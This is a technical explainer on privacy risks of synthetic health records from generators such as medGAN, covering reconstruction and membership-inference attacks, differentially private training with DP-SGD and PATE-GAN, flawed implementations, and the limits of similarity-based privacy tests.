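$$\min_{0 \le t_i \le 1} \; \sum_j \left| \hat{c}_j - \sum_{i \in \text{group } j} t_i \right|$$

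Here $t_i$ is the guess for patient $i$, and $\hat{c}_j$ is the number of patients in group $j$ who should have the hidden attribute according to the synthetic rate. Annamalai and colleagues defined each group by two known attributes. The attacker solves the problem with linear programming and rounds each $t_i$ to 0 or 1.

A nearest-neighbour test can miss this leak because no synthetic row has to resemble Anna's. Her HIV status slightly changes the HIV rate in every group she belongs to, and the attacker combines these small changes. The method recovers the whole HIV column at once, so it does not depend on a patient being an outlier.

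To rule out guesses from general knowledge, Annamalai and colleagues picked a random person whose known attributes were unique in the file, replaced that person's hidden attribute with the result of a coin toss, and then trained the generator. Without a leak, any attacker would be right 50% of the time. They ran 500 trials on each of two datasets, with 1,000 training records per trial. The datasets were a Californian census survey, with sex as the hidden attribute, and a log of San Francisco fire department calls, with one property of the responding unit hidden.

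The attack was most accurate against RAP, a generator designed to match the statistics of small combinations of columns. With a million synthetic records, it was right 87.4% of the time on the survey and 94.8% on the fire calls. The better of two earlier attacks, one of which searches for the nearest synthetic record, was 9.6 percentage points less accurate on the survey and 4.8 points less accurate on the fire calls. Searching for the nearest record can therefore reveal some of the same leak, but not its full extent.

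Accuracy was higher when more synthetic records were released. With 100 records, it was about 55% on both the survey and the fire calls. With 1,000, as many as the generator had trained on, it was about 72% on the survey and 73% on the fire calls. A hospital that tests a small sample and then publishes a large file will underestimate the risk.

The attack did no better than guessing against CTGAN, but CTGAN's statistics were also poor, with an average relative error on combinations of three attributes that never fell below 20%. Annamalai and colleagues found no setting in which a generator without differential privacy kept this error below 20% and the best attack's accuracy below 60%.

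The attacker must know every attribute except the one being inferred for everyone in the training file, which is much more than a neighbour would know. An attacker could have this information if a hospital shared a de-identified table without its HIV column and later published synthetic records that included HIV status. Annamalai and colleagues point to an American income survey whose producers released it both as individual records and in synthetic form.

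Nobody in these studies tried linear reconstruction on medGAN. To reconstruct a hidden code in medGAN's MIMIC-III file, an attacker could define groups using 571,915 pairs of other codes, far more than the 37,200 patients. But most of those pairs occur in few patients or none, and medGAN reproduces rare combinations poorly. The attack is more plausible against common diagnoses than against a rare disease, because medGAN closely matched pairs of common diagnoses in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark.

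### The most exposed patients

Stadler and colleagues chose their outliers by hand. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk for every patient in seven datasets of medical images, electrocardiograms and health records. The models it tested were diagnostic classifiers, not generators. The attacker submits a patient's record and uses the model's confidence in its prediction to infer whether the patient was in the training data.

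For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given record and 100 had not. The AUC for one record $x$ is the chance that a model from the first group is more confident about it than a model from the second:

$$\text{AUC}(x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

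Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the confidence (on a transformed scale) in each group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the fraction in brackets is 1.64, the AUC is 0.95. A patient's score is the highest among their records, since one recognisable record is enough. Taking the highest inflates the scores a little by chance, but with 200 models the random error near 0.5 is only about 0.04, which cannot explain scores of 0.95 or more.

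In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed, even though the attack's overall success was close to guessing. Larger models exposed many more patients. On a collection of skin photographs, the attack reached an AUC of 0.95 or higher for no patients with the smallest model, one in 10,000 with a larger one, and one in ten with the largest, which also made better diagnoses.

Knolle and colleagues then took the 1% of records with the highest scores and compared their make-up with that of the whole dataset. The last column of this table shows the share of each group's records that fall in the top 1%, calculated from the excess. For an average group, that share would be 1%.

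| Group | Dataset | Excess in the top 1% | Share of the group's records in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with Medicaid insurance | Emergency visits | +126% | 2.3% |
| Black patients | Emergency visits | +31% | 1.3% |
| Patients with cancer | Emergency visits | +18% | 1.2% |
| Findings suspicious of cancer | Mammograms | +1,179% | 12.8% |
| Extremely dense breasts | Mammograms | +755% | 8.6% |
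| Almost entirely fatty breasts | Mammograms | +90% | 1.9% |
| Benign findings | Mammograms | +60% | 1.6% |

Mammograms with suspicious findings were about 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset, although the models had learned only to classify breast density and never received the tumour findings. Most over-represented groups were small, contributing less than a fifth of the records. The link between group size and risk was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the difference. The top 1% are the records ranked most exposed within each dataset, so an attack on one of them would not necessarily succeed.

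Of these datasets, the emergency visits from MIMIC-IV-ED are the closest to medGAN's data. They cover 201,213 patients, with 64 clinical features per visit. Some of these patients remained highly exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaints and vital signs.

Knolle and colleagues warn that even the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate can hide the risk to patients with unusual records when a tester calculates it across all patients. If one patient in 10,000 is fully exposed, the overall true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01% rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. They therefore want audits to report the risk for each patient.

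### What carries over to medGAN

The direct evidence on medGAN comes from pooled tests by Choi and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues, none of which measured each patient's risk. Jiang and colleagues came closest, since their attack grew more accurate against nearly every generator when they gave more weight to rare codes. Stadler and colleagues tested a different GAN, CTGAN, trained on only 1,000 records with far fewer columns, and small training sets make leaks more likely. Knolle and colleagues found unequal risks in classifiers, so applying their finding to generators is an inference. They expect their type of attack to work on generators with little or no modification, but leave the test to future work.

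Other evidence makes the inference reasonable. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) cites studies in which memorisation by medical generative models depended on how rare and distinctive a sample was. Stibbe and colleagues conclude that a generator of health records may still have memorised some patients even if its average result is near random. They propose audits with planted labels, which a later section describes.

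A builder could apply Knolle and colleagues' design to medGAN by replacing the classifier's confidence with the distance from a patient's record to the nearest generated one. The same 200 generators would work for every patient, whereas Stadler and colleagues' method needs new shadow models for each patient. Jiang and colleagues trained medGAN on MIMIC-III in less than an hour, so 200 runs would take about eight days on one graphics processor. Each generator would train on only half the patients, so the test would probably overstate the risk from a generator trained on all of them.

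## Training with differential privacy

An audit with 200 generators could show a hospital which patients one attack exposes, but a stronger attack might expose others. Differential privacy limits how well any attack can work, even on the most unusual patient. Neural networks are usually trained with differential privacy using DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016.

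### DP-SGD step by step

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of records, so one patient with an unusual record can shift the average substantially. DP-SGD limits each record's influence by clipping its gradient, then adds noise to mask the influence that remains. *Differentially Private Synthetic Mixed-Type Data Generation For Unsupervised Learning* (Tantipongpipat, Waites and colleagues, 2019) describes one such update.

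1. Go through the file and include each patient in the batch with the same small probability $q$.
2. Compute the gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ for each included patient separately.
3. Clip it. If the gradient is longer than a limit $C$, shrink it to length $C$.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise to every entry, and divide by the expected batch size $b$.
5. Adjust the weights with the result, and record how much of the privacy budget the step has used.

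In symbols, steps 3 and 4 give

$$\hat{\mathbf{g}} = \frac{1}{b}\left(\sum_{i} \mathbf{g}_i \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \mathbf{g}_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \psi^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

where $\psi$, the noise multiplier, sets the amount of noise. With $C = 1$, gradients of length 0.5, 2 and 12 become 0.5, 1 and 1. The patient whose gradient was 12 is probably the one whose record the network fits worst, and that patient loses the most influence.

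The noise is large relative to the gradient. On MIMIC-III, medGAN's discriminator has about 580,000 weights, so with $\psi = 1$ and batches of 1,000, the noise vector has a length of about $0.76\,C$. The average clipped gradient is at most $C$ long, and much shorter when patients' gradients point in different directions. Training still works because the noise points in a different direction at each step and partly cancels out, while the common signal accumulates. Smaller networks and larger batches both reduce the noise.

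Each step reveals a little more, so the program keeps an account. The Rényi accountant, now the usual method, measures the cost of one step as a function $r(\alpha)$, adds up the costs over $T$ steps and converts the total:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha > 1}\left[\,T\,r(\alpha) + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}\right]$$

If every step used every patient, with noise ten times the clipping limit and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, 100 steps would give $\varepsilon \approx 5.3$ and 400 steps about 11.6, so four times the training would use a little over twice the privacy budget. Random batches greatly reduce the privacy loss per step, because a patient who is not in the batch cannot affect that step. Even so, medGAN's 1,000 passes through the data would use a large privacy budget, so a private version has to train for less time or add more noise.

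The accountant's lower estimate of privacy loss for random batches assumes that each patient enters a batch independently, as in step 1. Many training programs instead shuffle the file and cut it into batches of equal size. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) warns that this choice can significantly affect the privacy analysis, so a builder has to check that the code samples the way the accountant assumes.

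### Why the generated records inherit the guarantee

Any computation on the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the guarantee, as long as it does not use the real records again. A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's response to synthetic records, so training the discriminator with DP-SGD gives the generator the same $\varepsilon$ without adding noise to the generator's own updates.

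After training with differential privacy, the hospital can generate as many records as it likes. If the guarantee is sound, an attacker cannot exceed the privacy limit, even with a larger release or access to the discriminator.

But the guarantee covers only the uses of the real records included in the privacy accounting. Choosing a stopping point by comparison with real patients uses the records again, as do the column lists and highest counts mentioned earlier. So does training five generators and keeping the three that match the real data best, as Yan and colleagues did.

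### Protecting medGAN's networks

Training only medGAN's discriminator with differential privacy is not enough, because the decoder also learns directly from real records and helps produce every synthetic record released.

Tantipongpipat and colleagues built DP-auto-GAN, a model much like medGAN, and trained its encoder, decoder and discriminator with DP-SGD, but not its generator. They trained the autoencoder first, then kept it fixed while the GAN trained. medGAN keeps adjusting its decoder during GAN training, which would use no extra privacy budget because that step uses only artificial records. DP-auto-GAN's two training phases share one privacy budget. Adding their Rényi privacy losses before converting to $\varepsilon$, instead of converting each phase separately, reduced the total by about 30%.

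medGAN's minibatch averaging is a harder problem. The program attaches the batch average to every real record, so Anna's codes enter the discriminator's input for all 1,000 patients in her batch. Clipping shortens each patient's gradient to $C$, but removing Anna now changes the other 999 gradients as well. Each could in the worst case swing from one direction to its opposite, a change of $2C$. One patient's influence on the sum could then reach $1{,}999\,C$, while the noise is meant to hide $C$. The real change is probably much smaller, since one person shifts the average very little, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

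*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) identifies the same failure in batch normalisation, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, adds that it also affects any loss that does not split into one term per record. medGAN's own batch normalisation is harmless, because it sits in the generator, which never receives a real record. The average needs one of three repairs:

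- **Drop it.** The discriminator then judges records singly, and the builder needs another defence against mode collapse, such as the Wasserstein loss that DP-auto-GAN uses.
- **Add noise to the average itself.** The program clips each patient's row, adds noise to the sum and charges the cost to the budget. If it clips rows to length 4 (16 codes) and uses $\psi = 1$, the noise in each column's average is about 0.004. The frequency of high blood pressure survives this easily. The frequency of a code that one patient in 1,000 has does not.
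- **Average within small groups and clip each group's gradient as a whole.** Anna then affects only her own group. But a batch of 1,000 in groups of ten contains only 100 clipped gradients, so the noise in their average is ten times as large, and ten patients give a poor estimate of how common a code is.

### DPGAN and PATE-GAN

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*, applied differential privacy to medGAN's setting, using its network structure and one binary row for each of MIMIC-III's 46,520 patients. Their DPGAN uses the Wasserstein loss and adds noise to the discriminator's gradients. It clips the discriminator's weights to a narrow range rather than clipping the gradients, and Xie and colleagues prove that this also limits the length of any patient's gradient. As they added more noise, the code frequencies drifted from the real ones,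 and classifiers trained on the artificial records got worse.

The proof covers less than a hospital would need. To reach a given $\varepsilon$, it sets the noise at

$$\sigma_n = \frac{2q\sqrt{n_d \log(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $n_d$ is the number of discriminator updates before each generator update. That is one round of training, and the noise has to grow with the square root of the total number of updates. If training took 10,000 rounds, the same $\varepsilon$ would need 100 times as much noise. Xie and colleagues point out that an accountant can add up the rounds, but their theorem about the finished generator rests on the formula for one. Their algorithm also puts noise only into the discriminator's updates. If they pre-trained medGAN's autoencoder on the patients, as its original recipe requires, the decoder was outside the proof.

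PATE-GAN (Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar, 2019) uses noisy voting instead of clipping. *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN* (Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes the method. The program divides the patients into separate groups and trains one discriminator, called a teacher, on each. The teachers vote on whether each artificial record looks real, and the program adds random noise to the two vote counts. A student discriminator learns from artificial records labelled with the noisy result. The generator trains against the student, which never receives a real record.

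Anna's record is in only one teacher's training group, so it can change at most one vote. If 30 of 37 teachers classify a record as real, removing Anna's record leaves at least 29 of those votes, and moderate noise hides the difference. This holds however strongly her record influenced its teacher, so in principle a teacher could even train with minibatch averaging.

PATE-GAN is weak on rare diseases. With the original setting of one teacher per 1,000 records, medGAN's 37,200 training patients would give 37 teachers. A disease that affects one person in 5,000 would occur in about seven of those patients, so at most seven teachers would have it in their training data. The other 30 or more would probably vote that any record containing the disease's code is fake.

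### How much epsilon lets an attacker learn

As a formula, the limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference is

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta$$

The table applies it with $\delta$ near zero. The last column shows how sure the release could make an attacker who starts out 4% sure that Anna was in the training data.

| $\varepsilon$ | False positive rate | Highest possible true positive rate | Members caught out of 37,200, at most | Certainty about Anna, from 4% |
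|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2.7% | 1,011 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 2,031 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | All | 99.9% |

An attacker can learn little at $\varepsilon = 1$, but at $\varepsilon = 10$ the inequality permits a nearly perfect attack. These are upper limits, and actual attacks usually fall well short of them. Unlike the results of an attack test, the limits hold for each patient separately, so a patient with a unique combination of diagnoses has the same protection as one with only high blood pressure.

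### The patient as the protected unit

The guarantee protects whatever one record represents. If the file has one row per hospital visit, $\varepsilon$ limits what the release reveals about a single visit. Anna made three visits, so at $\varepsilon = 1$ per visit her own $\varepsilon$ can reach 3, which raises the factor in the inequality from 2.7 to 20. For the average patient in HALO's insurance data, with 34 visits, the guarantee would offer almost no protection. It would be weakest for the chronically ill, who have the most visits and often the most sensitive information.

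Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, state the general requirement that the two datasets in the definition must differ in all the data that contain information about one person. medGAN's format meets this requirement because each code vector already merges a patient's visits. Someone training a sequence model has to clip the gradient of each patient's whole history. If the program cuts long histories into pieces and clips each piece separately, a patient with ten pieces can have ten times the permitted influence.

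### The cost in useful data

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies. Their results differ greatly by type of data:

| Data | Measure | No privacy | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial health records | AUC | 80.0% | 66.1% ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 67.8% ($\varepsilon = 10$) |
| Medical tables | AUC | 98% | 70% ($\varepsilon = 1$) | 92% ($\varepsilon = 10$) |
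| Skin photographs | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% ($\varepsilon = 3$) | 61.2% ($\varepsilon = 10$) |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 84.0% ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | 87.4% ($\varepsilon = 7.9$) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 92% ($\varepsilon = 0.5$) | 99.3% ($\varepsilon = 8$) |

The generator in the first row is the closest to medGAN. It lost about 14 points at $\varepsilon = 1$ and recovered fewer than two of them at $\varepsilon = 10$. This suggests that much of the loss came from the changes DP-SGD makes to training, not just from the amount of noise. The imaging models did better partly because they started from weights trained on other images. When trained from scratch, the X-ray models learned nothing useful under DP-SGD. A hospital could try pre-training medGAN's autoencoder on a public dataset such as MIMIC-III, but the privacy guarantee would not cover the people in that dataset.

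The loss can be much smaller on medGAN's own data. Tantipongpipat and colleagues trained DP-auto-GAN on the 1,071 columns of MIMIC-III with $\varepsilon$ as low as 0.81 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The frequencies of the codes stayed close to the real ones, and predictions of one code from the others got only gradually worse as $\varepsilon$ decreased. By their account, DPGAN did worse on the same data even with $\varepsilon$ between 96.5 and 231. This is the best evidence that a differentially private medGAN is feasible.

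It is evidence about common diagnoses, however. For codes that few patients have, the generator returned nothing but zeros, and Tantipongpipat and colleagues left those codes out of the prediction results. To a large extent the guarantee itself demands this. Suppose a generator would never produce a certain code without the patients who have it. If only one patient has it, the definition allows the code to appear with a probability of at most $\delta$. With $k$ such patients, applying the inequality $k$ times gives

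$$P[\text{code appears}] \le \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

Suppose a code can appear in the synthetic records only if patients in the training data have it. At $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, differential privacy limits the probability that the code appears to 0.09% if five patients have it and 13% if ten do. From thirteen patients on, the guarantee sets no limit, although the noise may still obscure the code. No method with the same guarantee can exceed the limit for a disease that five people in the file have. Dropping codes with 20 or fewer occurrences, as Yan and colleagues did, already excludes such diseases.

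Small groups of people can disappear in the same way. When Tantipongpipat and colleagues tested DP-SYN, a competing private generator, on census data, it produced only members of the largest racial group at every $\varepsilon$ they tried. That group made up 85.5% of the real people. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy varies across demographic groups, and that most studies don't report it by group.

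The method of clipping matters too. Hyeong, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Membership Inference Attack against Tabular Data Synthesis*, trained CTGAN on census data with DP-SGD and with DPGAN's weight clipping. Both methods lowered the AUC of an attacker with the generator's parameters, which was 0.79 without them. Weight clipping kept the data more useful, while DP-SGD resisted that attacker better. But two of the three noise settings were 0.0001 or less, far too little for a meaningful $\varepsilon$, so much of the protection probably came from clipping and from lower-quality synthetic data.

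### Newer methods

The case against differential privacy in clinical work is based largely on GANs, which are hard to train even without noise. AIM (the Adaptive Iterative Mechanism) uses no neural network. It repeatedly picks a small table of counts, such as stress level by hours of sleep, adds noise to it, and fits a statistical model to all the noisy tables. It then draws artificial records from that model. It concentrates the privacy budget on relations the user has marked as important.

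Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues (2025), in *Aim High, Stay Private*, used AIM on data from a study of about 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont, who wore rings that measured sleep and heart rate and answered weekly questions about their health. They tested seven values of $\varepsilon$:

| | Real data | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 2$ | $\varepsilon = 5$ | $\varepsilon = 10$ | $\varepsilon = 20$ |
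|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in stress that a model explains ($R^2$) | 0.710 | 0.386 | 0.606 | 0.680 | 0.693 | 0.641 |
| Change in stress score per extra hour of sleep | −0.897 | 0.130 | −0.028 | −0.316 | −0.214 | −0.944 |

The first row shows little loss at $\varepsilon = 5$, and Ghasemizade and colleagues recommend that setting for this dataset. In the second row, however, the benefit of sleep at $\varepsilon = 5$ is about a third of its real size, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ sleep appears to raise stress. A researcher could use the file to build a prediction model or to decide which questions to ask of the real data, but not to estimate how much an hour of sleep helps. Ghasemizade and colleagues caution that even $\varepsilon = 5$ may be unacceptable in some clinical settings, such as a study meant to predict the dose of a critical drug.

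The result may not carry over to medGAN's data. The larger of the two student files had 108 columns, which form 5,778 pairs, while MIMIC-III's 1,071 columns form 572,985. The privacy budget does not grow with the number of pairs. The student data also contain repeated weekly rows, so unless the program treated all of a student's rows as one unit, $\varepsilon = 5$ protects only a single week of a student's data.

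TabularARGN, from the synthetic-data company MOSTLY AI, generates a row one column at a time, as HALO does. It has a single network and no batch average, so ordinary per-record clipping works. *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN*, by Sidorenko and Tiwald (2025) of MOSTLY AI, offers DP-SGD as an option, along with a rule for replacing categories that occur fewer than roughly five to eight times. Its main comparison with other generators used only early stopping and dropout (switching off random units during training) for privacy, so TabularARGN's good scores there do not show how much DP-SGD would lower them.

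Differential privacy degrades synthetic records too much for studying rare diseases or estimating effect sizes. The case against it is weaker for common diagnoses and prediction, where DP-auto-GAN and AIM, at $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 5, came close to the results without differential privacy.

### Code that broke its guarantee

All these figures depend on the program doing what the proof describes. Stadler and colleagues had already found that PATE-GAN code leaked more information than its privacy guarantee allowed. Ganev and colleagues examined six public versions, three of them released by some of PATE-GAN's designers, and found 19 privacy violations.

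Ganev and colleagues tested each version by using the membership inequality to calculate a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from an attack's results. If an attack catches 60% of members but wrongly flags 10% of non-members, the ratio is 6, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$. They set $\varepsilon$ to 1, ran two attacks 1,000 times each against every version and allowed for chance. The attacker had only the artificial records. One attack used an artificial worst case, and the other used a real person from a file of 858 women screened for cervical cancer. Under both attacks, all six versions leaked much more than $\varepsilon = 1$ allows.

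Some of the errors were basic. Two versions trained a single discriminator on all the records instead of using teachers, and did not track the privacy budget. In another, an indexing mistake gave every teacher the same group of patients. One version added noise of size $\lambda$ where it needed $1/\lambda$, and four read the range of each column directly from the data. The two versions that divided the patients correctly still leaked too much, and Ganev and colleagues suspect that PATE-GAN's own privacy analysis departs from the earlier method it is based on. If so, careful programming would not be enough. They reported the problems in June 2024, and by February 2025 nobody had fixed any of them, although two of the libraries involved each had more than 4,500 downloads a month.

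The violations also make private data look more useful than it is. None of the six versions matched the published quality, and the average shortfall, measured above chance, was between 25% and 77%. The oldest version came within about 3%, but only when Ganev and colleagues let it copy the exact share of each label from the real data, which the privacy accounting did not include.

A builder should therefore run such an audit before trusting a library's $\varepsilon$.

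### Choosing epsilon from the risk

Builders often pick $\varepsilon$ by custom, and values up to 10 are common in deep learning. Kulynych and colleagues propose starting from the risk the hospital will accept and working back to the amount of noise. They use the whole trade-off curve $f$, which gives the smallest share of members an attack can miss at each false positive rate. A single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ is a crude summary of this curve. A builder who knows only that $\varepsilon = 1$ cannot rule out an attacker's chance of success rising from 27% to 73%. The real curve of a procedure that adds Gaussian noise, such as DP-SGD, usually gives much better protection than that.

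Their main result covers re-identification, attribute inference and reconstruction of records with one formula:

$$\text{success with the release} \le 1 - f(\text{success without it})$$

A hospital might decide that no attacker's chance of success may rise by more than 15 percentage points, whatever it was before, and add just enough noise to ensure this. The method needs about 20% less noise than an older analysis for the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in a test on classifying the sentiment of short texts. The test did not involve generating patient records, but the reduction in noise comes from better accounting of the risk and would also apply to a private medGAN.

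The method also gives a lower estimate of the risk at large values of $\varepsilon$. The US Census Bureau released its 2020 state-level data at $\varepsilon = 10.6$. The standard conversion allows an attacker's success to rise by more than 99 percentage points, while Kulynych and colleagues' method limits the rise to 52, which is still large but leaves considerable protection.

They give a second figure for the same release that a hospital should treat with care. For an attacker trying to learn whether someone has a disease that affects one person in 10,000, they put the rise in accuracy at under 0.001 percentage points. They measure that rise from the attacker's best guess without the release. For such a disease that guess is "no", which is right 99.99% of the time, so even a release that revealed every diagnosis could add only 0.01 points. The figure is tiny mainly because the disease is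 rare, and it is a poor measure of the risk to the people who have it. Kulynych and colleagues warn that a badly chosen starting point can make a release look safer than it is. For a file that includes HIV or a rare cancer, the limit that holds for every starting point is safer to use.

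## Deciding whether to release the generated records

Once a hospital has trained a generator, it has to decide who may have the generated records. Testing their privacy with a shadow-model attack can take more than a thousand training runs, so companies and researchers often rely on similarity scores instead. These scores measure how close synthetic records are to real ones and take under a second to compute on a small file.

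### Two common similarity scores

The distance to closest record (DCR) is the distance from a synthetic record to the nearest real one. For code vectors, it can be the number of columns that differ, so a DCR of 0 means an exact copy. According to *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025), DCR is meant to detect generators that output slightly altered training records.

A raw distance is hard to interpret because short records match by chance, as they did in medGAN's own tests. Testers therefore add a comparison with patients the generator never used. *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) proposes checking whether the real record nearest to each synthetic one belongs to a training patient or to one of an equally large held-out group. If about 50% of the nearest records belong to training patients, that is evidence that the synthetic records are no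 closer to one group than to the other. In another version, the file passes if the 5th percentile of distances from synthetic records to training patients is at least as large as the 5th percentile of distances from held-out patients to training patients.

Nearest-neighbour adversarial accuracy measures how well two sets of records mix. For a set of real records $R$ and a set of synthetic records $S$, it is

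$$AA(R,S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\text{share of } R \text{ with } d(r,S) > d(r,R) \;+\; \text{share of } S \text{ with } d(s,R) > d(s,S)\Big)$$

where $d(r,S)$ is the distance from a real record to its nearest synthetic one, and $d(r,R)$ the distance to its nearest other real one. The result is about 0.5 when nobody could tell the sets apart, near 0 when synthetic records hug the real ones, and near 1 when the sets lie far apart. The privacy score is the difference $AA(\text{held-out},S) - AA(\text{training},S)$, which should be close to 0. *Reliable Generation of Privacy-preserving Synthetic Electronic Health Record Time Series* (2023) applies it to hospital measurements after flattening them.

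The average of the two shares can mislead. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the accuracy is 0.5, which looks perfect although both shares are bad. *Generating Synthetic Genotypes using Diffusion Models* (2024) reports the shares separately for this reason.

Here is an invented example with the six columns used for Anna earlier. The generator has trained on Anna, who has every code except diabetes, and on Ben, who has only high blood pressure. Carla (diabetes and high blood pressure) and David (high blood pressure and heart failure) are the held-out patients. The generator produces four records:

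| Synthetic record | Distance to nearest training patient | Distance to nearest held-out patient | Distance to nearest other synthetic record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes, high blood pressure, heart failure | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| HIV | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Diabetes, high blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two generated records lie closer to a training patient and two to a held-out one, and the average distance is 1.25 for both groups. The adversarial accuracy is 0.125 for both groups, so the difference is 0. By these measures, the generated records resemble the two groups equally.

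The file still leaks information about Anna. If the generator can produce only codes that occur in its training data, the third record proves that someone with HIV was in that data, and Anna was the only one. The scores do not reflect this because the third record differs from Ben's in two columns and from Anna's in four. The file would fail the 5th-percentile test, but only because the first record is an exact copy of Ben's. That copy reveals almost nothing, since a great many people have only high blood pressure.

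### Files that pass and still leak

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found the same leak in real data. They trained CTGAN on census records in which one person had the native country "Holland-Netherlands". When that person was in the training data, 92% of the synthetic files contained the value, and otherwise none did. An attack on this person reached an AUC of 0.94. Every file passed the tests, and the synthetic records with that country were not the closest to that person's record.

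This was the worst case in a larger experiment. Yao and colleagues applied IndHist, BayNet and CTGAN, the generators that Stadler and colleagues had attacked, to three datasets of census and bank records, and produced more than 10,000 synthetic files. In seven of the nine combinations of generator and dataset, every file passed the 5th-percentile test and two related ones. The researchers also ran shadow-model attacks on 100 unusual people in each combination. The attacks still reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for many of these people in most combinations, and 0.8 or more for some. In one combination 12% of the files failed, and the attack worked just as well on the files that passed.

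Attacks on all 1,000 people in the training file, using BayNet on census records, had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 people and at least 0.8 for 54. Every synthetic file had again passed the distance to closest record (DCR) test, and moving the test's cutoff anywhere between the minimum and the 10th percentile did not change the result. The average DCR did not show which people were at risk either.

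Newer generators gave the same result. Yao and colleagues trained two diffusion models ten times each, and all twenty synthetic files passed the distance-to-closest-record (DCR) test. But an attacker with only the synthetic records could identify more than 5% of the training-set members from most files, and more than 10% from some, without wrongly flagging any of 200 non-members.

These attackers had plenty of data from the same population and knew which generator the data holder had used. The data were ordinary tables, not diagnosis codes, and the only fully tested training file had 1,000 people, a size at which generators leak more. The share of exposed people would probably be lower for a medGAN trained on 37,200 patients. Distance checks would still have the same blind spot, because a distance adds up the differences across all 1,071 columns and one revealing code changes it by only 1.

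Some attempts to improve a privacy score make privacy worse. A hospital might delete every synthetic record that exactly matches a training patient, but *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment* warns that the deletion itself leaks information. If high blood pressure is the most common single diagnosis, yet none of 37,200 released records has that code alone, a reader can conclude that someone in the training data had only that code.

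Access to the similarity scores can also reveal training records. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes an attacker who can draw records from a fitted generator and look up their scores. The attack recovered 78% to 100% of the outliers in the training data. Differential privacy in the generator did not prevent this, because the scores are computed directly from the real records and the privacy guarantee does not cover them. Attackers rarely have such access, but a hospital could grant it by accident through an online service that generates files and reports a score for each one.

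If the synthetic records are clearly closer to the records of training patients than to those of held-out patients, the generator has copied something and the hospital should not release the file. Passing this similarity test means only that the generator has not copied on a large scale.

### A cheaper attack

Shadow models find more leaks but need far more computation. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026) is a compromise that needs two training runs. The tester splits some of the patients into two groups, A and B, and trains one generator on each, adding the same shared patients to both if there is too little data. The tester then trains a classifier to tell the two synthetic files apart and checks whether it can sort the real patients of A and B into the right groups. If the generators have learned only general patterns, its AUC on these patients is 0.5.

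Scassola and colleagues compared the method with others on three datasets and up to 11 generators. They counted a leak when the AUC exceeded 0.5 in every repetition, usually four:

| Test | Training runs | Combinations in which it found a leak |
|---|---|---|
| DCR | 1 | 3 of 33 |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 22 of 33 |
| ReMIA | 2 | 24 of 33 |
| Shadow models, typical person | 1,200 | 9 of 21 |
| Shadow models, outlier | 1,200 | 19 of 21 |

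With four repetitions, chance alone would produce a "leak" about 6% of the time, or in two of the 33 combinations, so DCR detected almost nothing. ReMIA did much better, but its scores hardly correlated with those of the shadow-model attack on outliers (0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement). A generator with a good ReMIA score can still expose the most unusual patients in its training data. The three datasets contain census and housing records, not patient records, and Scassola and colleagues work for Aindo, whose own generator was among those they tested.

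### How medical researchers test privacy

Many studies of synthetic health data don't test privacy, and those that do rely heavily on the weaker tests. *A Scoping Review of Privacy and Utility Metrics in Medical Synthetic Data*, by Kaabachi, Despraz and colleagues, examined 73 studies from January 2018 to July 2024. Privacy was a reason for using synthetic data in 67 of them, but only 31 of the 67 (46%) evaluated it, while 70 of the 73 evaluated how useful the data were. Only eight used a generator with differential privacy.

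Most of the studies that evaluated privacy measured how similar the synthetic records were to the real ones. Kaabachi and colleagues point out that some studies treat closeness to the real data as a sign of both quality and privacy risk. A single similarity score cannot establish both that the records are good and that they are safe to release.

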